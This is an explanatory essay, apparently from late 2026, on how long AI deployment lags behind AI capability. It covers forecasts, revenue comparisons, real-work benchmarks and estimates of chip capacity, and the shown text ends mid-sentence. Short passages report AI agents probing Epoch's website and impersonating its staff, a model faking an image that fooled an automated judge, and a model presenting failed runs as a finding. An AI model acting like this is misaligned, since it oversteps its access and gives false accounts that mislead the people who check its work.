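# How much the gap between AI capability and mass deployment delays economic transformation

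## What the deployment gap is and how the argument about it began

The deployment gap is the time between when AI systems become able to do a large share of human work and when they do it. The first date depends mainly on research, while the second also depends on chips, electricity, managers, regulators and, for manual work, robots. Forecasting when AI will transform the economy requires both dates, but many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can do most of what people can do, give only the first.

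Opinions on the length of the gap range from about a year to several decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that diffusion will remain slow in high-consequence tasks. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes this. People who agree about the pace of AI research can still differ by twenty years about when ordinary working life will change.

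### The two dates

The capability date is the date at which an AI system exists that can do a stated share of work as well and as cheaply as people. The share has to be stated because a system that can do a tenth of office work may come years before one that can do nine tenths. The deployment gap is the time between the capability date and the point when AI actually does that share of work. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and governments, accounts for part of the gap but not necessarily all of it, because a firm that wants to use AI may be unable to get the computing power to run it.

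Economic transformation can be defined as the point when AI does half of the work now done on computers, or as the point when output grows by about 30% a year. The growth figure comes from reports for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Tom Davidson's report set the threshold at growth above 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, while Ajeya Cotra's set it at 20–30%, roughly ten times the present rate, as the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett points out in a reply to a critic. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

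The two definitions can give very different dates, so two forecasters who both say "2040" may be predicting different events. AI might do half of all computer work while construction, farming and nursing go on much as before, and total output might then grow only somewhat faster than usual. Barnett's critic also listed ways AI could change the world without showing up in growth figures: the statistics may leave out digital goods, governments may deliberately hold growth back, or AI may wreck civilisation.

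Even a careful definition of the gap can use different shares of work for its start and end. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" that starts when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends when it does half of them. This gap is shorter than one measured at 90% throughout. It is also shorter than one measured at 50% throughout, because AI should be able to do half the jobs before it can do 90%. His numbers are still among the clearest anyone has put on the question.

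### When the gap is second-order and when it dominates

The date of transformation is the capability date plus the gap:

T = C + G

Here T is the date of transformation, C is the capability date, and G is the deployment gap in years. Let R be the width of the range in which a forecaster thinks C will fall. The gap dominates if G is larger than R. It is a second-order factor if G is smaller, because adding it then moves the forecast by less than the forecaster's uncertainty about C.

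A forecaster who places the capability date between 2030 and 2045 and expects a two-year gap would place transformation between 2032 and 2047. Leaving out the gap would make the forecast two years too early, but its range is already fifteen years wide, so the forecaster should spend any extra time on the capability date.

If the capability date lies between 2029 and 2032 and the gap is twenty years, transformation falls between 2049 and 2052. Settling the argument about research progress would change that estimate by at most three years, while leaving out the gap would change it by twenty. A gap that long is conceivable. The essay *why i think ai take off is relatively slow* puts the spread of electricity at up to forty years, but predicts that AI will spread faster.

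Both cases treat the gap as a known number, which it isn't. A long gap of known length shifts the forecast without widening it, while an uncertain gap does both. If errors about the gap are independent of errors about the capability date, their variances add:

σ_T² = σ_C² + σ_G²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. With a spread of 7.5 years in the capability date and 1 year in the gap, the total is about 7.6 years, and the gap has added almost nothing. With 1.5 years in the capability date and 8 in the gap, the total is about 8.1, nearly all of it from the gap. Independence is a doubtful assumption, though. If the capability comes late, chipmakers will have had more years to build, and the gap may be shorter for that reason. The two errors would then partly cancel.

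Alexander's estimates fall between the two cases. He gives a 25% chance that the capability arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the middle half of his distribution spans eighteen years. For the gap, he gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. His median gap is therefore second-order by the test above, because ten years is less than eighteen. But it is still more than half as large as the uncertainty about capability, and ten years matters to someone choosing a career. He declines to give a 75% figure for the gap because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then, so his estimates don't describe the longest gaps, which are the ones that would outweigh the uncertainty about capability.

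### Three sources of delay

One source of the gap is a shortage of hardware. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model. Inference, which means running the finished model to do work, uses chips for as long as the work lasts. To replace accountants, a company with a model that can do their job also needs enough chips, and enough power for them, to cover the hours that accountants now work.

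A convenient unit for this is the AI worker, the amount of running AI that does as much as one full-time person on tasks the AI can do. The unit measures output, so one AI worker need not be one copy of a program. A single running copy, or concurrent agent, can run 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Running all week, an agent that does as much per hour as a person amounts to about 4.2 AI workers, and one that does a quarter as much amounts to about one. Because the unit covers only tasks the AI can do, a hundred million AI workers that can write contracts but not lay bricks add nothing directly to bricklaying.

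Organisations may also be slow to adopt AI that is already on sale. Someone has to approve the purchase, connect the system to the firm's records, check its work, and change the jobs around it. Barnett has argued that a large corporation would wait for a long record of reliability before giving a language model the chief executive's job, even if the model already behaved like a chief executive. People have a lot of informal experience of how human employees fail and very little of how AI fails, so they may hold back from using AI even where it is already better.

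Work can also stall when AI lacks a complement, something it needs before its output is worth much, such as robots or legal permission. Alexander attributes almost all of his probability of a gap longer than ten years to regulation. Yet he notes that regulation has delayed Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by only about five years, and he expects AI to start in jobs that need no permit and build up evidence there that wins permission elsewhere. Which complements are missing depends on the threshold. AI could do half of all computer work without new robots, but it is much harder to see how output could grow by 30% a year without many of them.

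It is tempting to estimate each delay and add them up. That is a mistake when they run side by side. Suppose that after the capability date it takes three years to build enough chips, eight years for firms to reorganise, and five years for legislatures to act, and that all this starts at once. The gap is eight years, not sixteen:

G = max(hardware, adoption, complements)

Slow adoption is then the binding constraint, meaning that speeding it up is the only change that would raise deployment at once. Building the chips in one year instead of three would not bring the transformation any sooner. Cutting the adoption time to four years would shorten the gap only to five, because the legislatures would still need five years.

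Delays do add up, however, when one must finish before another can start. For example, a hospital cannot begin reorganising until a regulator has approved the system. If a delay began before the capability date, only the part remaining on that date counts. This matters for chips because companies are already building data centres.

Uncertainty about the delays also lengthens the expected gap. Suppose each of the three delays is equally likely to be two years or ten, independently of the others, so each averages six years. The gap is two years only if all three delays are, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is ten years, so the average gap is nine. A forecaster who estimates each delay separately and expects a gap of about six years will therefore be too low, even if each estimate is correct.

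### Barnett's post and the first replies

Much of this argument took shape in 2021 under a forum post by Barnett, "Three reasons to expect long AI timelines" ("timelines" are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive). His first reason was deployment lag, since most technologies take decades to go from first development to wide effect. His second was that people were overestimating how general current methods were, as people in the 1950s and 1960s had overestimated what computer chess would lead to. His third was that regulation would slow AI, as it had slowed nuclear power. He thought these reasons together would add a few decades to the forecasts of the time, and he found it hard to see transformative AI arriving within fifty years.

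One reader objected that the same three points would apply to almost any technology, from smartphones to reusable rockets, and that nothing in them yielded the figure of fifty years. Someone could have made the same argument forty years earlier, the reader said, and predicted transformative AI for about 2031. This reader accepted that the considerations pointed towards later dates but thought they added about five years, and another reader gave a similar figure. Barnett answered that he had meant to supply considerations that existing forecasts left out, not to weigh up everything. That is a fair defence of the post, but it means abandoning the fifty-year estimate.

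Others doubted that AI would spread as slowly as earlier machines. One wrote that software can be sent over the internet in moments, and Steven Byrnes compared a fully capable AI to a highly skilled immigrant, who finds work in weeks. A sceptic replied that Americans teleworked an average of 5.8 days a month in 2020, and that if AI took over all of that work within one year, productivity would rise by about 29%, only just past a threshold of 25% annual growth. This estimate is rough, since it treats every working day as equally productive. But replacing remote workers would raise productivity only once, so something else would have to keep expanding to sustain 30% growth year after year.

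The longest-lasting objection is about whether the date AI becomes capable matters more than the date it is widely deployed. Several readers cared mainly about the danger from very capable systems, so they gave more weight to what happened inside research laboratories than to what companies had released to customers. Rules against replacing workers with AI would do little about an AI that escaped from a laboratory. However, a summary of the post pointed out that people can still intervene until a technology has wide effects, which makes the later date more useful for decisions unless AI improves itself so fast that the two dates merge. A participant in the forum discussion of *broad timelines* said the purpose of such forecasts is to learn the deadline for influencing AI. That deadline could fall well before AI does half of any kind of work. The deployment gap is therefore central to questions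 about wages, jobs and growth, but may matter much less to questions about losing control of AI.

Barnett soon shortened his own timelines. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, published in April 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included high scores on standard tests for AI, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash dishes. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Barnett had written under the offer that he saw a "huge gap" between AI doing well on a handful of tests and AI reshaping the economy. The bet did not measure that gap, so the loss is evidence about capability but little evidence about deployment.

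In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), he moved his median date for growth above 30% a year, or an event of comparable significance, to 2047, with the single most likely date around 2035. Most of his reasons concerned when AI would become capable enough. After ChatGPT, he believed that language models could reason over long sequences. He had also come to expect larger training budgets, and a model he built had produced a median of 2037. Only one revision directly concerned the deployment gap. He had previously imagined regulation causing a twenty-year delay, but now thought three to ten years more reasonable. He still considered such delays underrated, and still expected AI to be competent, general and dangerous well before it could push growth past 30%. Assuming no coordinated delays, no unrelated catastrophes and no basic error in his picture, he would lean towards a date before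 2039. The roughly eight years between 2039 and his median reflect the chance of catastrophe and error as well as delay, so they are not an estimate of the gap.

### What an estimate needs

One criticism of the 2021 post survived the change in Barnett's forecasts. His critic complained that the three arguments were only reasons why AI might take longer, other things being equal, and that nobody had combined them with everything else in a model. Barnett thought that someone could build such a model, and granted that until then the size of the effect would remain uncertain. Building one means finding these quantities:

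1. the share of work that AI can already do, as distinct from work that firms have merely been slow to give it;
2. the number of AI workers that existing chips can run;
3. the rate at which that number can grow;
4. the time that earlier technologies took to spread;
5. the extent of AI use in firms today, and its measured effect on output and jobs;
6. the degree to which tasks left to people hold back the value of everything AI does;
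7. the speed at which robots and physical production can expand;
8. the amount by which AI speeds up its own development, and with it the other quantities;
9. the way these quantities depend on one another, which decides whether the delays overlap or add up.

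## Telling slow adoption from missing ability

Outside software development, companies still give AI very little of the work they pay people to do. They may be slow to adopt models that work, or the models may not be able to do the work. If companies are slow, models can already do a good deal of office work and the deployment gap has begun. If the models fall short, the gap has not started yet, and today's low use is a poor guide to how long it will last.

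### The immigrant argument

In the 2021 replies to Barnett, Steven Byrnes compares an AI that can do everything people do to a skilled immigrant. Employers don't redesign the company before the immigrant arrives. The immigrant learns the procedures, asks colleagues about whatever the manuals leave out, and works around the rest. Byrnes argues that such an AI could manage this too, because fitting into an organisation is one of the things people do. If a company has to spend two years rebuilding its processes around an AI system, the system lacks an ability that an ordinary recruit has.

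The argument applies only to a drop-in worker, meaning an AI that can take over an existing job without the company reorganising its work. If a system can do only 60% of the tasks in a job, someone has to split the job, decide who checks the AI's part, and find other work for the employee's freed hours. The comparison with immigrants gives no reason to think this happens quickly. Companies may therefore take years to adopt a system that can do half the tasks in most jobs, but may adopt one that can do nearly all of them with hardly any delay.

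Two further limits apply even to a drop-in worker. A foreign-trained doctor cannot practise until a regulator accepts the qualification, so skilled immigrants sometimes wait years. And an economy that absorbs one immigrant in a few weeks might take longer to absorb a new workforce as large as its existing one.

### Patel's case that diffusion is an excuse

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quoted Byrnes and applied the argument to present-day AI. He wrote that blaming slow diffusion for the low use of AI outside coding is "cope", an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities.

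His reasoning starts from the difficulty of hiring people. A new employee needs weeks or months to learn how a company works, whereas an AI could read all the company's messages and shared files in minutes. It could also immediately learn whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring is also risky, because employers cannot easily tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire costs a lot. Economists call this a lemons market, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about. A company that had found one good AI worker could avoid the problem by running more copies of it.

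Companies hire people all the time, and AI workers as good as people would be easier to hire. If the models were that good, companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI. They spend far less, so Patel concludes that the models are not as good as people.

Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objects that no laboratory can afford separate training for every small task like this, since slide preparation varies between laboratories and the tasks themselves vary, whereas a person learns each one from a few corrections.

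Patel's own business is a better example, because he is an AI enthusiast and has no purchasing department to get past. Slow adoption can hardly explain why he still hires people for jobs such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He has tried for years to build AI tools for these jobs, but he says the models do them to a standard of about seven out of ten and he cannot coach them to improve as he would an employee.

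The argument is weaker for large companies. An AI can read every message and file in minutes only if someone lets it, and few employers give a newcomer that much access on the first day. Their caution has some basis. *Our latest work*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists three events in October 2026 in which AI agents from an outside evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. Employers also have reason to vet a model for longer than they would vet a person, because a weakness in the model affects every job where it is used.

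The months a company spends finding out whether it can trust an AI system are hard to classify. They look like slow adoption, but a more reliable system would take less time to check, so part of the delay comes from missing ability.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered the argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He described two exponential curves, one for the ability of the models and another, lagging behind it, for the spread of AI through the economy. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but he still expects this to take time.

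His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which a developer working alone can install and use immediately. A developer at a large company could do the same, but first the lawyers have to agree, security and compliance staff have to approve the product, and someone has to set up accounts for everyone. Executives who do not follow AI closely have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Individuals and young start-ups therefore adopt a given product many months before a large food distributor does. The delay can vary, though. Amodei said that many large companies were shortening their usual purchasing process for Claude Code, and had moved much more slowly when Anthropic was selling them only direct access to its models.

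Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can use a computer as an office worker does. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow within one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Because of this uncertainty, he limits how much data-centre capacity Anthropic orders.

Amodei heads a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in blaming slow adoption on his customers' procedures rather than his product. But he also named a shortfall in the product. Asked when AI could do a video editor's job, he said that one thing "actually blocking deployment" was computer use, the ability to operate ordinary programs through the screen. Scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, but he thought the models still had to become more reliable.

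### Where Patel and Amodei disagree

Patel and Amodei agree about more than their exchange suggests. Amodei rejected the claim, which Patel put to him, that AI has basically reached AGI and only slow diffusion hides it. He said that if the "country of geniuses" existed, everyone in Washington would know. Patel accepted that adoption would slow things slightly.

Amodei and Patel differ by about a decade on when the capability will arrive and by perhaps two years on the gap that follows, though their definitions of the capability are not identical. Amodei gave roughly even odds that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within one to three years of the interview (2027 to 2029), and 90% odds that it would arrive within ten. He then added a gap of one or two years, or five at most. Patel expects AGI, which he defines as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, a decade or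 two after December 2025, with little delay afterwards.

The disagreement is over whether AI has to learn on the job before it can do most work. Amodei thinks it may not have to. Models acquire very broad knowledge in training and can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. A model can therefore start work after reading a large body of code that a new engineer may need six months to understand. He thinks this broad knowledge and capacity for long inputs may be enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue, and that there is a good chance of solving on-the-job learning within a year or two anyway.

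Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code itself is a written record of most of what a newcomer needs to know. He doubts that many other jobs have such a record. If he is right, heavy use of AI should stay concentrated in programming and other well-documented work until models can learn as they go. If Amodei is right, it should spread to poorly documented jobs as models get better at using computers, without any breakthrough in learning.

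### The revenue test

Patel's strongest evidence is AI companies' revenue, which he wrote was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) below what it would be if the models matched human knowledge workers. In that essay he compared revenue with knowledge workers' pay, which he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year. In the interview he used everyone's wages, which he put at more than $50 trillion without giving a source.

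The usual measure of an AI company's revenue is its run rate, current revenue scaled up to a full year. Amodei said that Anthropic's run rate had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9–10 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's finance chief said its run rate passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026).

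The later figures come from press reports that neither company has confirmed. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) cites one source for the company's run rate at the end of July, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) cites unnamed sources.

| | Late 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | over $20 billion | about $70 billion (unconfirmed) |
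| Anthropic | $9–10 billion | over $65 billion (unconfirmed) |
| Together | about $30 billion | about $135 billion |
| Share of $50 trillion in wages | 0.06% | 0.27% |
| Orders of magnitude below wages | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Patel overstated the gap between AI revenue and wages when he put it at four orders of magnitude. That would mean revenue of $5 billion against $50 trillion in wages, but the two companies were already taking in about six times that much when he wrote. Compared with the $20 trillion paid to knowledge workers alone, their revenue was 2.8 orders of magnitude smaller. The correction does little to weaken his argument, since their revenue was still only 0.06% of the $50 trillion.

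Since then, if the press reports are right, revenue has grown about four and a half times in some nine months, closing about 0.65 orders of magnitude of the gap to $50 trillion. It would have to grow by the same factor almost four more times to close the rest. Patel had expected the models to start earning hundreds of billions a year by 2030, and they seem to have passed the first hundred billion in 2026. By his own measure, AI has become useful faster than he expected. Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 fits a company of about the reported size, although investors' money can pay for computing too. The newsletter writer Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and listed companies have to publish audited accounts, so better figures should follow.

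Even exact figures would not show which explanation is right. Revenue as a share of wages is roughly a product of three things:

revenue / wages = a × d × p

Here a is the share of paid work that AI can do to the required standard, d is the share of that work employers have handed over to it, and p is the price of the AI as a fraction of the wage it replaces. If AI costs a tenth as much as a person, a share of 0.27% means that a × d is 2.7%. AI could be able to do 3% of all work, with employers using it for 90% of that, or 90% of all work, with employers using it for 3% of that. The first case is Patel's and the second is an extreme version of slow diffusion, but both produce the same revenue.

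The formula is also only approximate. Some people pay for AI to do things that no one was ever paid to do, which inflates the revenue. The total for OpenAI and Anthropic also leaves out every other seller. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to measure *a* directly.

### Tests of ability on real work

A good test of ability gives a model real work and judges the result as a customer would. No company has to decide whether to adopt the model, so failure has to mean missing ability. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, comes close to this. It consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, which the organisers collected from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder. The projects include architectural plans, product models, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each has a client's brief, the input files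 and the work that a paid professional delivered. Human judges compare the AI's version with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, or 6 projects, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (corrected from 16.1%), or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

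Some of the rise may come from better test conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it accepted the draft or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the human work cost $600 on average. But a client who gave every project to Fable 5 and threw away the failures could pay up to about $950 for each acceptable result, before paying anyone to check the work. On this mix of projects, Fable 5 may therefore have matched people in neither quality nor cost. A client who knew in advance which projects would succeed would pay much less per acceptable result.

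The index is weighted towards visual and audio work, which may be harder for current models than ordinary office work. It also counts a nearly finished project as a failure, although a professional might save hours by starting from it. But each project comes with a complete brief, so the AI does not have to find out what the client wants, which is a large part of many jobs.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and tuned it so that its verdicts on earlier models matched the human ones. The automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its actual 3D model, and a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the mismatch. Anyone who trusted the automated score would have thought GPT-5.5 almost three times as capable as it was,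 and might have blamed the difference on companies being slow to adopt it.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher tried the same thing with three of his own tasks, and AI agents failed all three. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after two rounds of comments, about forty in all, it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into the newsletter software but made up the footnotes. He gave agents a 50% chance of doing the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by about the end of 2028.

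By October, Epoch had turned this into a regular test of six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task, but the models may be less than two thirds of the way there, because the remaining requirements may be harder. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A reader who missed the mistake would have drawn a false conclusion, so someone at Epoch still had to check everything.

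Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither those two nor the other four models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is one small organisation judging by its own taste, and employees also hand in drafts that need revision. But Epoch's staff study AI for a living and were trying to automate their work, so reluctance to adopt AI probably doesn't explain the result.

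The failures seem related to context, as Patel's argument predicts. GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations, but each GDPval prompt supplies the details the task needs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. Its finance example gives the model about 2,000 files from a mock company purchase, and the model has to work out which ones matter. According to *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a second-hand account on the business website Under30CEO, the best model completed 12% of the work when the test was released in early November, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The tasks are also longer and harder than GDPval's, so context cannot explain the whole difference.

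Some people who test these systems rate them more highly. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, after the model wrote six games for a tiny keyboard that had no public instructions and planned a small business from one request. But the article's definition of AGI covers intellectual tasks done on a computer and explicitly excludes most actual jobs, where such tasks are only part of the work. A model can therefore excel at these tasks and still be unable to do a worker's whole job.

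### Two comparisons that separate the causes

Tests like these measure ability on a few hundred tasks. For the rest of the economy, the revenue formula suggests two comparisons. The share of work that a company gives to AI is a × d, and each comparison holds one factor constant.

The first compares how much different companies use the same model. If the work is the same, a is the same for all of them, and any difference in use comes from d. For example, if start-ups give a model 24% of their programming and large companies give it 6%, the fourfold difference is due to adoption. Amodei makes this kind of comparison in his account of Claude Code, and he puts slow companies many months behind quick ones. But the work may differ, since a large company's developers often maintain old code that the model handles badly. The comparison also misses any delay that all companies share, because it measures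 only how far slow companies lag behind quick ones. Surveys can extend the comparison to more firms if they record which model each firm uses and for what.

The second comparison looks at one company before and after a new model arrives. Its lawyers, managers and habits are the same both times, so a sudden change in use comes from the new model. If the large company's share had jumped from 2% with the old model to 6% with the new one, the old model's lack of ability would have been holding it back. If a clearly better model arrives and use hardly changes, the obstacle is probably inside the company.

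This comparison can mislead because use may rise even without a better model, as staff get used to AI and prices fall. The company can correct for this by also tracking a task on which the new model is no better than the old one. If use rises by 10 percentage points on the improved task and by 4 on the other, only about 6 of the 10 come from better ability. The company should also measure its output instead of asking staff how productive they feel. Patel mentioned a study in which experienced developers thought AI tools had made them more productive, when they had become about 20% less productive.

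For example, Epoch's test used to include making a basic chart. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the start of September 2026, makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from the test. Hong and colleagues reported on 26 October that Epoch now partly automates the task in its daily work. Adoption therefore took less than two months once the ability existed. Few companies follow new models as closely as Epoch does, and making a chart needs no legal approval, so two months is probably close to the fastest adoption possible.

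## Counting the AI workers that existing chips can run

Even a company that adopts AI as quickly as Epoch needs chips to run it. If every employer handed its office work to AI in the same year, there could be far too few chips to do it all. Published estimates of how many AI workers the hardware can support range from a few hundred thousand to billions. Some of that spread reflects real uncertainty, but much of it arises because the estimates cover different chips or use different definitions of a worker.

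### The calculation

The number of AI workers is the capacity of the chips, times the share in use, divided by the capacity that one worker's output needs:

N = K × u / c

Here N is the number of AI workers, K is the most output the chips could produce in a day, u is the share of K used for the work, and c is the output needed to match one person's working day. Analysts usually measure output in tokens. Suppose a company's chips could generate 100 billion tokens a day, half of that goes to office work, and matching one person's working day takes a million tokens. The company can then run 50,000 AI workers.

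Few AI developers disclose which chips they have, so K is usually an estimate too. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes how researchers infer a developer's chip stock from its spending and electricity supply. They then convert the stock into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, by comparing how many 8-bit arithmetic operations each chip and an H100 can do per second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

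Developers keep some chips for training and research, and the chips that run finished models rarely reach their rated speed. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used 44% of its chips to run finished models in 2025, and that those chips ran at 5–30% of their rated speed. The share in use was therefore only 2–13% of the total rated speed of OpenAI's chips.

The hardest input to estimate is c, because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day's work. Analysts have tried estimating it from the speed of human thought, the tokens a model uses on tasks that people have also been timed doing, and the price of those tokens.

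### Why memory limits how many agents run at once

To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from memory. It also has to fetch the key-value cache, a record of everything the agent has read and written so far. Agents running on the same chips can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download. The weights take up about 500 gigabytes. The cache for 8,000 tokens takes 0.28 gigabytes and grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so 128,000 tokens need about 4.5 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory. Once the weights are loaded, the remaining memory limits the rack to about 46,000 agents holding 8,000 tokens each, or about 2,900 holding 128,000 each, regardless of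 how fast the chips compute.

Memory speed also limits how fast the agents can run. At its rated speed, the rack can read its entire memory about 43 times a second, and each read gives every agent one more token, so each of the 2,900 agents would get at most 43 tokens a second. When Epoch compared its model with benchmark results, real systems reached only about 30% of the rated speed, which would leave each agent with 13 tokens a second. Epoch assumes that users will accept no fewer than 35. A provider can make up much of the difference by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check, or it can run fewer agents on the rack.

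Chips can therefore look idle when their memory is full. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes systems that use little of both their arithmetic speed and their memory speed because they have no memory left to hold more requests. Agents make this worse by carrying long histories. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from text already in the cache. Those tokens take little computation to process, but the chips still have to hold them in memory.

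H100-equivalents leave out all this because they count only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so it counts as one H100. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by how many agent requests they can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. Nvidia's newer GB300 counts as eight H200s on this index, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). But when Epoch checked the index against a real model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, measures this capacity directly by replaying recorded coding sessions and counting how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed.

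### Epoch's count for OpenAI

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI generates each day. For the first estimate, they put the company's computing power for running models at the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. They guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, uses between 50 and 300 billion of its weights for each token. At two operations per weight, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce about 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

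They based their other estimate on usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. They added a quarter for software companies that use the model directly, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. They found Google's figure of 35 trillion a day somewhat reassuring, although Epoch later judged that Google's published totals very likely include the text given to its models as well as the text they generate.

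To convert tokens into workers, the three researchers first assumed that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute. That comes to around 240,000 tokens over eight hours, at which rate OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. But a GPT-5 token may not represent as much work as a token of human thought, so they also used software tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. On those tasks, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million AI workers.

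Combining these conversions, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The post's subtitle says "tens of millions", which is why summaries of it disagree. The median is the better figure to use because the calculation supports it. But the top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, so even the order of magnitude is in doubt.

Workplace AI use gives some support to the METR conversion. Epoch's article on the compute crunch estimates that Meta's employees each use about 1 million output tokens a day, and that the $300 a day some Apple engineers may spend would buy about 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. Both figures are far above 240,000, and these employees still do part of the work themselves. Some of that use may be wasteful, since the employer pays.

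Another approach is to divide the number of operations the chips perform per second by the number a human brain performs, often put at 10¹⁵. By this measure, OpenAI's chips would match only about 100,000 people. Epoch describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000.

Half of the token estimate behind the 7 million AI workers is based on messages that ChatGPT was already sending, so OpenAI would have had to switch ChatGPT off to use all of them for office work.

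### Epoch's count for chips shipped through 2027

A year later Epoch estimated how many agents could run on all the world's new AI chips, and Li and Bye (2026) summarise the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Epoch starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its supply limits chip production. It uses projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300 chips, or their equivalent, manufacturers could build. It then calculates the number of agents from benchmarks of how many requests those chips can serve and estimates of what an hour of an agent's time costs.

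The full report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, estimates that those chips could run 33–171 million agents at once using frontier models, the most capable ones available. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number in the billions with efficient open models. Many of the chips did not yet exist when Epoch published this in October 2026, and Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay the chips' use.

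These are agents, not workers. Because they can run all week, each one that matches a person's hourly output counts as 4.2 AI workers:

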